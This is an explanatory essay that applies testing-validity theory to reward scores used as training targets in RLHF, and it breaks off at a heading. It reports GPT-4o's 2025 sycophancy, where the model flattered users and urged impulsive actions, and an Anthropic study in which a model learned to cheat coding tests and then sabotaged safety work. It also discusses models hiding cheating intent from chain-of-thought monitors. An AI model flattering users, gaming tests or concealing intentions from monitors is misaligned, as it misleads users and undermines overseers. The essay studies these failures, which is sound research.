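# Validity arguments for reward scores used as training targets

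## What is a reward score, and what does it mean to call a use of it valid?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a single number, the reward score, which represents the answer's quality. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, build reward models because people cannot read and grade every answer a system produces in training. In the most consequential use of the scores, developers train the system to produce higher-scoring answers, which makes the score an optimization target.

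Educational and psychological testing has used numbers like reward scores for much longer. A test score stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or anxiety. For about a century, testing specialists have argued over what evidence a person needs before drawing a conclusion from a score or acting on it. They call this subject validity. Samuel Messick brought the older, separate kinds of validity under a single concept, and Michael Kane recast validation as laying out an argument and checking it. Both treat validity as a property of an interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. Good evidence for one use of a reward score may therefore be poor evidence for another.

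### How comparisons become a score

People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so most reward models are trained on such choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer.

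The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which means roughly 73 people in 100 should prefer the Ramaphosa answer. A gap of 2 would give 88 in 100, and a gap of 0 would give 50. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73, because the formula uses only the gap.

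To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list. Training then adjusts the whole network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. In the example, the person's choice had a predicted probability of 73%, so training widens the gap between the two scores slightly. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, which had a predicted probability of only 27%, training would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

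Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 20 from every score for another would not change how well the scores fit the data. So if an answer about geography scores 3 and a poem scores 2, we can't conclude that the geography answer is better.

The size of a gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. The gap can be large for a trivial improvement in layout that nearly every annotator notices, and small for the correction of a dangerous error that most annotators overlook. We also can't tell from a single choice why the annotator made it. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate than its rival, but it was also longer and more cautious, and only the pattern across many other comparisons can separate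 these features. If length and accuracy usually go together in the data, a reward model may learn to score answers higher for being longer.

### What developers do with the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train against a reward score. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. Finally, they run a loop in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A common algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, which keeps each update small. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers for each prompt.

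Training on the score alone tends to go wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without any real improvement. For this reason developers usually subtract a penalty, and the policy is trained to maximize

average reward score − τ × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its starting probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant τ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

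The two answers about South Africa show how much τ matters. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer a probability of one half, and their scores differ by 1. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The higher-scoring answer's probability rises to 73% if τ is 1 and to 99.995% if τ is 0.1. The same one-point gap can therefore mildly favor one answer or nearly eliminate the other, and the comparisons that produced the scores do not determine which of these the developer should want.

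Best-of-n is a simpler way to raise the score. The developer draws n answers from the policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but the answers people receive can change a great deal. An answer in the top 1% by reward score turns up on average once in a hundred draws. With n at 100, the selected answer comes from that top 1% about 63% of the time.

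Other uses put less pressure on the score. A developer can compare two systems by their average scores, filter a training set by dropping low-scoring examples, or monitor a deployed system for signs of trouble. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models are closely related to the automatic metrics researchers use to evaluate generated text, since both take text as input and return a judgment of its quality. He distinguishes them by their purpose. Reward models supply a signal for improving a system directly, while metrics help people find where it needs improvement.

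| Use of the score | What the developer does | Does the scored system change in response? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two systems | Averages each system's scores over the same prompts | No |
| Monitoring | Looks for low or falling scores in service | No, unless someone acts on an alarm |
| Filtering data | Keeps high-scoring answers as training examples | The system that wrote them does not; a system trained on them does |
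| Best-of-n | Keeps the highest-scoring of n answers | The policy does not; the answers that people receive do |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates the policy toward higher-scoring answers | Yes, over and over |

The boundaries between these uses are loose. A developer who compares a hundred versions of a system and releases the highest-scoring one is doing something close to best-of-n, but choosing among systems instead of answers. Filtering starts to resemble reinforcement learning if the developer trains the system on its own best answers and repeats the process.

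These uses depend on different properties of the score, and some of the differences follow from the formulas. Adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change which answer best-of-n selects, because every candidate answers the same prompt. The constant also cancels out of the penalized training objective and any comparison of two systems on identical prompts. But it can distort filtering, where a single cut-off for the whole dataset might remove every answer to one type of question. Monitoring has a similar weakness, since a fall in the average score may only mean that users have begun to ask about other things.

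The sizes of the gaps between scores matter in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, so stretching the gaps doesn't change its choice as long as the order stays the same. In reinforcement learning, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving τ. A reward model that ranks every set of answers correctly is therefore good enough for best-of-n, but its gaps could still be badly wrong for training.

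The last column of the table shows a still larger difference. Developers check a reward model on answers from existing systems, and comparing those systems means scoring similar answers. But reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction the score rewards, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the check.

According to Gehrmann's history of the field, before learned reward models became common, researchers trained translation, summarization and image captioning systems to raise scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference text. These were established evaluation metrics with known faults, and training on them produced text that scored highly but was not fluent. A record as an evaluation metric was therefore not enough to make a score a good training target. This doesn't mean every metric fails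 as a target, since later metrics that compared meaning instead of wording reduced the problem significantly. Researchers evaluated a newer metric, BLEURT, first as a metric for translation and later, separately, as a reward model.

### From a valid test to a supported use

Testing specialists call the quality that a score stands for its construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies validity theory to AI evaluation, distinguishes a construct from a criterion, which can be measured directly. Its main example is a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One might conclude from the results that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is a criterion, because one can set the questions and count the correct answers. One might instead conclude that the system has reached the level of a human expert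 in mathematical reasoning, which is a construct. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the same evidence, so it needs much more support.

A reward score can be read in the same two ways. "People from this pool of annotators would usually choose answer A over answer B" is a claim about a criterion, and a developer can test it by asking them. "Answer A is more helpful" is a claim about a construct. The fitting procedure is designed to support the first claim, but developers generally care about the second. Developers also want different things from an answer. Gehrmann notes that human preferences cover more than output quality, for instance whether a system refuses the requests it should refuse, and that such judgments depend on the application and its policies. Two companies could therefore both describe their reward models as measuring helpfulness and mean rather different things.

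The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* jointly with two other organizations, the National Council on Measurement in Education and the American Psychological Association. The 2014 edition defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the test's proposed uses. Professional guidance has thus moved away from calling a test itself valid or invalid, though people still do. Shepard (2016) stresses that this wording makes interpretation and use a single idea. On her reading, a tester does not settle what a score means before considering how to use it, because research on validity has to ask whether a test is adequate for a specific purpose.

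The definition is still current. In June 2024 the three organizations appointed a sixteen-member committee to revise the 2014 edition, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), but the official website still offers the 2014 text as the latest in English. In Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, validation also applies to proposed interpretations and uses, and more ambitious claims require more support. Salaudeen and colleagues describe this view of validity as widely held but not universal, and cite Denny Borsboom among those who see validity differently.

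For example, suppose a school district tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If the scores predict how well children perform in kindergarten, the district has good grounds for reading a low score as a sign that a child would struggle. It does not yet have grounds for claiming that turning the child away is best, since the children with the lowest scores might gain the most from attending. To support that claim, the district needs evidence about what happens to such children when they are admitted and when they are not, rather than more evidence that the scores predict performance.

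"This reward model is valid" is also an incomplete statement. It could mean that the evidence supports reading a higher average score as a sign that annotators would prefer one system's answers to another's on prompts like these. It could also mean that the evidence supports training this policy to raise this score, from this starting point and with this penalty, in order to obtain a more helpful system. The first claim describes answers that already exist, whereas the second predicts the effect of an intervention that changes which answers there will be to score.

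OpenAI makes a distinction of this kind for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that OpenAI's automated graders do not see this text during reinforcement learning, though the company uses it for monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If graders penalized such admissions, training could remove the admissions and leave the cheating. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses earlier training runs in which OpenAI's graders did see chains of thought, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

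The evidence for a reward model is often a measure of how well it ranks outputs. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on a benchmark of difficult pairs in which the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. From Chinese into English, it was correct only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. So even a claim about ranking needs limits, in this case the direction of translation. The 86% figure is respectable evidence that CometKiwi can tell better Chinese translations from worse ones among those that existing systems have produced. It doesn't show what a translation system would write after thousands of updates toward higher CometKiwi scores, so a developer needs more evidence before training a system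 against the score.

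## What does Messick's theory ask of a reward score, and when do bad consequences count against it?

Testing specialists used to divide validity into three types. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores predicted some outcome of interest, and construct validity if its scores behaved as expected under a theory of the quality being measured. A publisher with good evidence for one type could offer it in place of the others. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called this view fragmented and complained that it left out the values behind a score and the social effects of using it. He proposed a single concept instead, defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of interpretations and actions" based on scores.

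Training a policy to raise a reward score is an action based on scores, so Messick's validity judgment has to cover it. He wrote about tests that people take, but he used "score" broadly, to include any summary of consistent behavior and even ratings of objects, such as the quality of artistic products. A number that rates a chatbot's answers easily fits that usage.

Messick also distinguished a score from the construct it is meant to measure. A test score is only one indicator of reading ability, and researchers can always add others. Similarly, a reward score is one of many indicators of helpfulness, including expert reviews and records of whether users solved their problems. If these indicators disagree, the developer has to find out why rather than define helpfulness as whatever the reward model scores highly.

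### Six aspects of one judgment

Messick distinguished six aspects of validity so that people judging overall validity would not overlook something important. The last column of the table applies each aspect to a reward score.

| Aspect | What a tester needs to find out | A question about a reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover the important parts of the construct | Do the comparisons include the medical and legal questions that users will ask? |
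| Substantive | Whether people really use the mental processes that the test assumes | Did annotators check the facts, or pick the answer that sounded more confident? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring rule matches the way the parts of the construct fit together | Can a warm tone make up for a wrong drug dose? |
| Generalizability | Whether scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks | Do high scores still indicate good answers in Hindi, or after training has changed the policy's style? |
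| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Do scores rise with experts' ratings, and stay flat when an answer only gets longer? |
| Consequential | What values the interpretation carries, and what the use brings about | Do users of the trained system make better decisions, and is anyone worse off? |

Reward models are usually evaluated by how accurately they pick the answer that people preferred, which is evidence mostly for the external aspect of validity. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, restates Messick's list and notes that practitioners know this aspect best. Accuracy provides convergent evidence, meaning that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. Messick also asked for discriminant evidence, meaning that the score differs from measures of other things. A reward model could agree with annotators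 80% of the time because it gives higher scores to good answers or because it gives higher scores to long ones. Comparing its scores with word counts would help distinguish these two explanations.

The structural aspect of validity, which concerns how a test combines points into a score, is easy to miss. Messick looked at Kane's 1992 argument for a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions, but none concerned how the test added up its points. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and Messick wondered whether separate minimum requirements for each skill would place students better. A reward model also reduces everything about an answer to one number, so friendliness, accuracy and layout can compensate for each other, and nobody chose how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

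Messick did not require every kind of evidence in every case. If a study is impractical, the validity argument can rely more on other evidence, but whoever leaves an aspect out must argue that the omission is defensible. He also called validation a continuing process, since scores may lose their meaning in new groups or settings. A school might reasonably recheck a test every few years, but evidence for a reward score can go out of date after only hours of training.

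### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick named two major threats to validity. They are construct underrepresentation, where the score leaves out something that belongs to the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where the score responds to something outside it. He thought every assessment has both, so the practical task is to find out how much of each there is.

Irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. A history test with needlessly hard wording gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when extraneous clues in a question or its format let someone answer correctly without the ability being tested, or when the material happens to be familiar. For example, a musician who has already practiced a piece will do well if an examiner presents it as a sight-reading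 exercise.

This kind of easiness occurs when a policy gains reward through length or formatting. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every hundred words, regardless of content. Between answers of 200 and 250 words, the bonus differs by 0.05, which moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 51%. If most answers in a validation set have similar lengths, the flaw will hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy. But a policy can learn to write 1,200 words where 200 would do, and the padding adds a full point. That equals the gap between the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers, so with τ at 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would almost never write the short answer.

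Irrelevant difficulty also has a counterpart in reward scores. A correct but blunt answer may score below its real quality because annotators disliked the tone. Training on that score then makes such answers rarer, whereas an unfairly low score on a history test doesn't change how much history a poor reader knows.

Underrepresentation also does more damage in training. Suppose annotators seldom check whether the sources an answer cites exist. Someone comparing two existing systems then can't learn much from the scores about whether their citations are real. In training, an invented citation rarely lowers the score, and may raise it if citations make answers look authoritative. The policy can therefore lose a quality that the score leaves out, even if it had plenty of that quality at the start.

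People may disagree about what is irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas could count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had included it in a broader construct they called mathematical power. Length and formatting raise the same difficulty, since a longer answer is sometimes more thorough and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. A developer therefore can't label all the variance due to length as irrelevant. Someone has to say how much detail a helpful answer should contain, then check whether the score keeps rising beyond that point.

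### When a bad outcome counts against a use

Messick included consequences in the judgment of validity by arranging validity in a two-by-two matrix. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it, and the rows separate evidence from consequences as grounds for doing either.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, relevance to the purpose, and utility in the setting |
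| Consequences | Construct validity and value implications | All of the above, plus social consequences |

For a reward score, the top-left cell holds the evidence that higher scores indicate more helpful answers. The top-right cell adds evidence that the score is relevant to the kind of training a developer plans and that the benefits of training on it outweigh the drawbacks. The bottom-left cell covers the values implied by the score's name. A higher score sounds like something everyone should want if it is called "helpfulness", but less attractive if it is called "annotator approval". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes helpfulness as a contested concept because it involves trade-offs that annotators weigh differently according to their values. The bottom-right cell adds what happens when developers train on the score, including side effects.

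Messick admitted that the cells overlap. For instance, social consequences are a form of evidence, and any use of a score involves some interpretation of it. Shepard's article includes the stronger criticism that the matrix was a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that are inherently connected. The matrix is still a useful reminder that construct validity appears in all four cells but is enough alone in only one.

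Messick wanted testers to consider likely consequences in advance so that they would know where to look for side effects and have time to act. Good consequences also need evidence, so a developer who justifies training by promising a more helpful assistant should be able to show that the assistant became more helpful to users.

Messick held that the outcomes of using a score bear on what the score means, so they belong within construct validity. He therefore explicitly rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type. AI research still uses the term. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social-science measurement problem, makes consequential validity one of several "lenses" and credits Messick with proposing it.

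Messick also did not think that a bad outcome by itself makes a use invalid. His rule is that "adverse social consequences should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity", and he names construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance as the sources. So a tester has to establish what caused the bad outcome.

Suppose a bus company hires drivers by a written test of traffic rules, and applicants with limited English fail more often. If they fail because the questions use long, complicated sentences, the harm comes from irrelevant difficulty and counts against using the test. If they know fewer of the rules, the test has measured their knowledge correctly, and Messick would treat the harm as a problem of social policy. The company might still change its hiring, but that would not correct a measurement error. If drivers have to read notices at work, though, some of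 the reading difficulty may be relevant, at least for predicting how well they will do the job.

Messick suggested that testers also compare a proposed use with its alternatives. The company could assess applicants differently, or it could hire people who fail and teach them the rules. For a reward score, the alternatives might include more training on good examples written by people, a different reward, or using the score only for monitoring. A use that passes the attribution rule may still be worse than one of its alternatives.

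Some measurement specialists object that including consequences overburdens the concept of validity. Messick replied that values had always been part of what scores mean, and that his framework only made them explicit.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a case that fits the rule fairly well. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the later and more detailed account, says that as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

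OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once. It says the criteria include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

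Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, gave generally positive results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

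The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics for such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. So users' immediate approval was part of both the training signal and the test. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, both would share the same error. The testers who spent time with the model were reacting to something these measures underrepresented.

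Whether the thumbs data were at fault depends on what OpenAI took them to mean. They were probably a decent record of which answers pleased the people who pressed the buttons. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason to use the data to find faults. As a measure of helpfulness, though, the data contain irrelevant variance, because an answer can earn approval by agreeing with a user who is wrong. They also underrepresent what the user learns only later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, emphasizes this second problem, saying that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

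Another possibility is that OpenAI chose the wrong construct. If it had wanted a model that pleased people as much as possible with each message, the goal would have been bad, but the thumbs data would have been a reasonable measure of it. However, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the stated goal was better than the outcome.

The weighting probably best explains what changed in April, and it belongs to Messick's structural aspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal and loses by 2 points on the thumbs signal. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it loses by 0.2. At a τ of 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would write the frank answer 98% of the time under the first weighting and 12% of the time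 under the second. A moderate change in weights can therefore reverse a model's behavior even though each signal is as accurate as before and passes the same checks.

If this explanation is right, the harm counts against the use under Messick's rule, because the new weighting gave the irrelevant part of the thumbs signal too much influence on the total. But the evidence for the explanation is limited. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It could separate the effect of the weighting from the other changes by training versions that differ only in the weight of the thumbs signal and measuring sycophancy in each.

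In response, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. These changes address both threats. But long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, and users might stay satisfied with a model that flatters them well.

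### A score that records the majority correctly

The attribution rule is harder to apply when a score is accurate and its use still harms someone. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, direct answer to a certain kind of health question, and 40% prefer a longer one that explains the reasoning. A well-fitted reward model scores the short answer about 0.4 points higher, which is the correct gap for a 60–40 split under the Bradley-Terry formula.

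The trained policy need not preserve that split in preferences. If the starting policy writes each answer half the time and τ is 1, the trained policy writes the short answer 60% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, so people who prefer the other answer hardly ever get it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyzes this two-answer case and concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference." The paper notes that the same mechanism affects trivial choices. If people are almost indifferent between two synonyms, the trained policy may still use one of them nearly every time, though few people would call that a harm.

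The starting policy can distort the result too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example using the penalized objective with τ = 1. If the starting policy wrote the short answer, which most people prefer, 99% of the time, the trained policy writes it 99.3% of the time. But a policy that started out writing the long answer 99% of the time still writes it 98.5% of the time after training. The paper calls the extreme form of this distortion preference collapse, and argues that replacing KL divergence with other measures of the same family would not prevent it. In its experiment on Llama-2-7B, the preferences implied by the reward model were more even than the starting model's probabilities, so training could discard information about the minority that the score still contained.

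Under Messick's rule, whether the harm to the minority counts against the score's validity depends on the construct. If the developer claims only that the score shows what most people in the pool would choose, the score omits nothing relevant and includes nothing irrelevant, and the harm would be a problem of social policy. If the developer claims that the score shows what is helpful to the person asking, the score fails to account for who is asking, and the harm comes from construct underrepresentation. Developers usually want to make the second claim, so they should not be able to answer the objection by switching to the first after something goes wrong.

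*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives evidence against the second claim. Its experiments mix preference data from two groups of users in different proportions and fit a single reward model to the combined data. When one group is much smaller, the reward model fails to capture that group's preferences. The score therefore ranks answers badly for those users before policy training begins, and the paper predicts poor results for them afterwards.

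The rule has a gap between these two readings. A developer might have an accurate record of a 60–40 split and openly intend to serve both groups in proportion, but use a τ that produces 98–2. The fault is in how strongly the developer optimized the score, which is neither too narrow nor too broad for that purpose. Messick introduced his two sources of invalidity with "such as", so one could add others, and his matrix requires evidence of relevance and utility for a use. But he gave no guidance on harm that comes from optimizing an accurate score too hard, presumably because schools and employers don't have a setting like τ on their tests.

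Messick's advice to compare alternatives helps more. *MaxMin-RLHF* fits separate preference models to clusters of users, then gives priority to the worst-served group when training the policy. It reports better results for the minority than training on a single reward model. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also separates the groups when learning rewards. In its controlled setting, overall alignment accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Both improved, so at least in that setting there was no need to sacrifice the majority. This may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, because real users do not arrive sorted into groups and a small group supplies few comparisons to learn from.

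A simpler remedy would be to count each comparison from the minority 1.5 times. In the health example, the two sides would then balance, the gap in scores would fall to zero, and training would not change the policy's mix of answers. Messick discussed a similar practice in employment testing, where some programs adjusted the scores of minority groups to reach a desired social outcome. He thought such adjustments changed the meaning of the original construct, and he wanted psychologists to distinguish them from valid assessment. A reweighted reward score would likewise reflect a decision about how much each group's preferences should count, and would no longer estimate what the pool prefers. That may well be the right decision, but the developer should state it and defend it as a decision.

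In its first account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default "can't capture every preference", and that it was working on a choice of default personalities. This choice would avoid some of the conflict between groups, but it would do little about sycophancy if some users choose the personality that flatters them.

### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

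In November 2025, Anthropic published research in which it gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The rewards came from automated tests of the model's code rather than from a reward model, but the problem is the same because a program could pass the tests without solving the task. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing those tests. For instance, it sabotaged AI safety work and cooperated with people who had harmful aims.

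Passing a test by cheating is a clear case of construct-irrelevant easiness. The model learned to cheat because the tests rewarded cheating, and learning to cheat led to the later misbehavior. Under Messick's rule, the wider harm therefore counts against using those tests as a training target, even though it appeared in other tasks.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehavior mostly didn't appear. The tests had the same flaw in both cases, so the flaw alone can't explain how much harm followed, and the way the instructions presented the cheating also mattered.

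Messick's rule does not settle how to divide responsibility between two causes like these. On the most natural reading, the harm is still attributable to the tests, because better tests would have given the model no cheats to learn. But a developer comparing alternatives would also have to consider keeping the flawed tests and changing the instructions, which might take less work than finding every flaw. That would fix the less obvious harm, but the model would still cheat at programming, which was the original harm.

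Anticipating consequences, as Messick asks, is also much harder in this case. The developer of a school test can guess that hard wording will hurt poor readers, because the harm appears in their scores. Here, someone who read every program that the tests scored could have found only cheating at programming. To discover the other consequences, the researchers had to examine the trained model on tasks that the reward had never covered.

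## What claims must hold before a reward score is used as a training target?

Messick's six aspects give a developer a long list of evidence to consider but little help in deciding what to look for first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, saw this as a general problem in testing. Testers had detailed instructions for each kind of study but only vague advice about which studies to do, so they tended to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get.

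Kane's solution was to start from the tester's reasoning. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a score relies on a chain of inferences and assumptions, most of them unstated. Kane called this chain the interpretive argument, and later the interpretation/use argument. Writing it down shows the tester which evidence is needed. The validity argument is the separate case for believing that the chain holds.

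### Kane's method

The tester begins by stating what they want to conclude from the score and what they want to do with it. They then list the inferences that lead there. Van der Walt, in *The meaning and uses of language test scores*, lists five kinds in Kane's approach, and a college algebra test can illustrate all of them:

- **Scoring** goes from a student's written answers to a number.
- **Generalization** goes from these questions on this day to similar questions on other days.
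- **Extrapolation** goes from test questions to algebra elsewhere, such as in a calculus course.
- **Explanation** goes from the score to a reason for it, such as the student's skill in algebra.
- **Decision** goes from all this to an action, such as placing the student in a course.

These steps are easy to overlook. Kane pointed out that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without mentioning the date, the room or the professor who marked it, and so assume that none of these made a difference. He also admitted that there is no sharp line between generalization and extrapolation.

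Next, the tester names the assumptions behind each inference. Kane thought that most bad arguments about scores fail because of a doubtful assumption, often an unnoticed one, and that errors of logic are easier to find and fix. The tester makes a preliminary case from existing knowledge, revises the argument or the test if necessary, and then tries to refute the assumptions that still look weakest. More evidence for an assumption that everyone already accepts adds very little.

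Every study adds new assumptions, so a tester who tried to check them all would never finish. Kane proposed treating some assumptions as background knowledge. For example, a psychologist who measures reaction times does not first test the physics behind the electronic timer. The tester can stop when none of the remaining assumptions seems seriously doubtful, having judged how plausible the argument is without proving it. A new objection can reopen the question.

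### A placement test in Toulmin's terms

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced a vocabulary for arguments that makes a single inference easier to examine. *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) applied it to tests. The claim is what someone wants to establish, and the data are the particular facts they start from. A warrant is a general statement that justifies inferring the claim from the data, and backing is the evidence for the warrant. A rebuttal is a reason the inference might fail in a particular case. In Mislevy's example, Sue solves a logic puzzle, which suggests that she is good at analytical reasoning. But she may have guessed, and spending less than ten seconds on the puzzle would support that explanation.

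Kane's main example was a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in calculus or a remedial algebra course. Toulmin's terms fit the example well, though Kane did not use them. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and John scores 60. The data are his score and the cutoff, and the claim is that he should take remedial algebra first. The warrant is that students who score below 70 lack algebra that the calculus course requires. For backing, the college could study which algebra the calculus course uses and check how students with different scores have done in it.

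Kane discusses two rebuttals that have different effects. If the questions were so wordy that they tested reading, the score is a poor measure of John's algebra, and any conclusion drawn from it is in doubt. If the calculus instructor teaches the necessary algebra during the course, the score may still be a good measure of John's algebra, but it gives the college no reason to keep him out of calculus.

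The college also relies on assumptions unrelated to measuring algebra. The remedial course has to teach the missing skills, because otherwise even a perfect algebra test would be useless for placement. Students who take the course must do better in calculus as a result, and students who pass the test must gain little from the course. The college must also have good reason to prefer placement to redesigning calculus so that everyone can keep up.

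Kane later made this a general principle. Validating an interpretation is not enough to validate a use based on it, and the interpretation may still hold even if that use is rejected.

### Machine-learning benchmarks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts Kane's method to benchmarks, which are standard datasets that researchers use to compare machine-learning models. In this version, researchers define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence.

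Their first case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort images into fixed classes. The most modest inference from a model's score is that it will make about as many errors on new images of the same kind. This holds if the evaluation images are independent of the model, randomly sampled from one fixed distribution, and numerous enough. To say that the field is getting better at image classification, researchers need two further inferences, from ImageNet to other classification problems and from ImageNet to image classification as a general ability.

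In their second case, the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did poorly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or important facts that the dataset didn't record.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead recommends estimating capabilities by applying formal models from psychological measurement to benchmark results.

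The arguments about benchmarks support conclusions about models or the world, whereas an argument for training on a score must justify an action that changes what the score measures. Each update to the policy changes the distribution of answers, so the condition that requires one fixed distribution is hard to meet.

Nobody appears to have published a complete Kane-style argument for using a reward score as a training target. The two arguments below are therefore new, and they apply his method to an invented case.

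### Two arguments for one reward model

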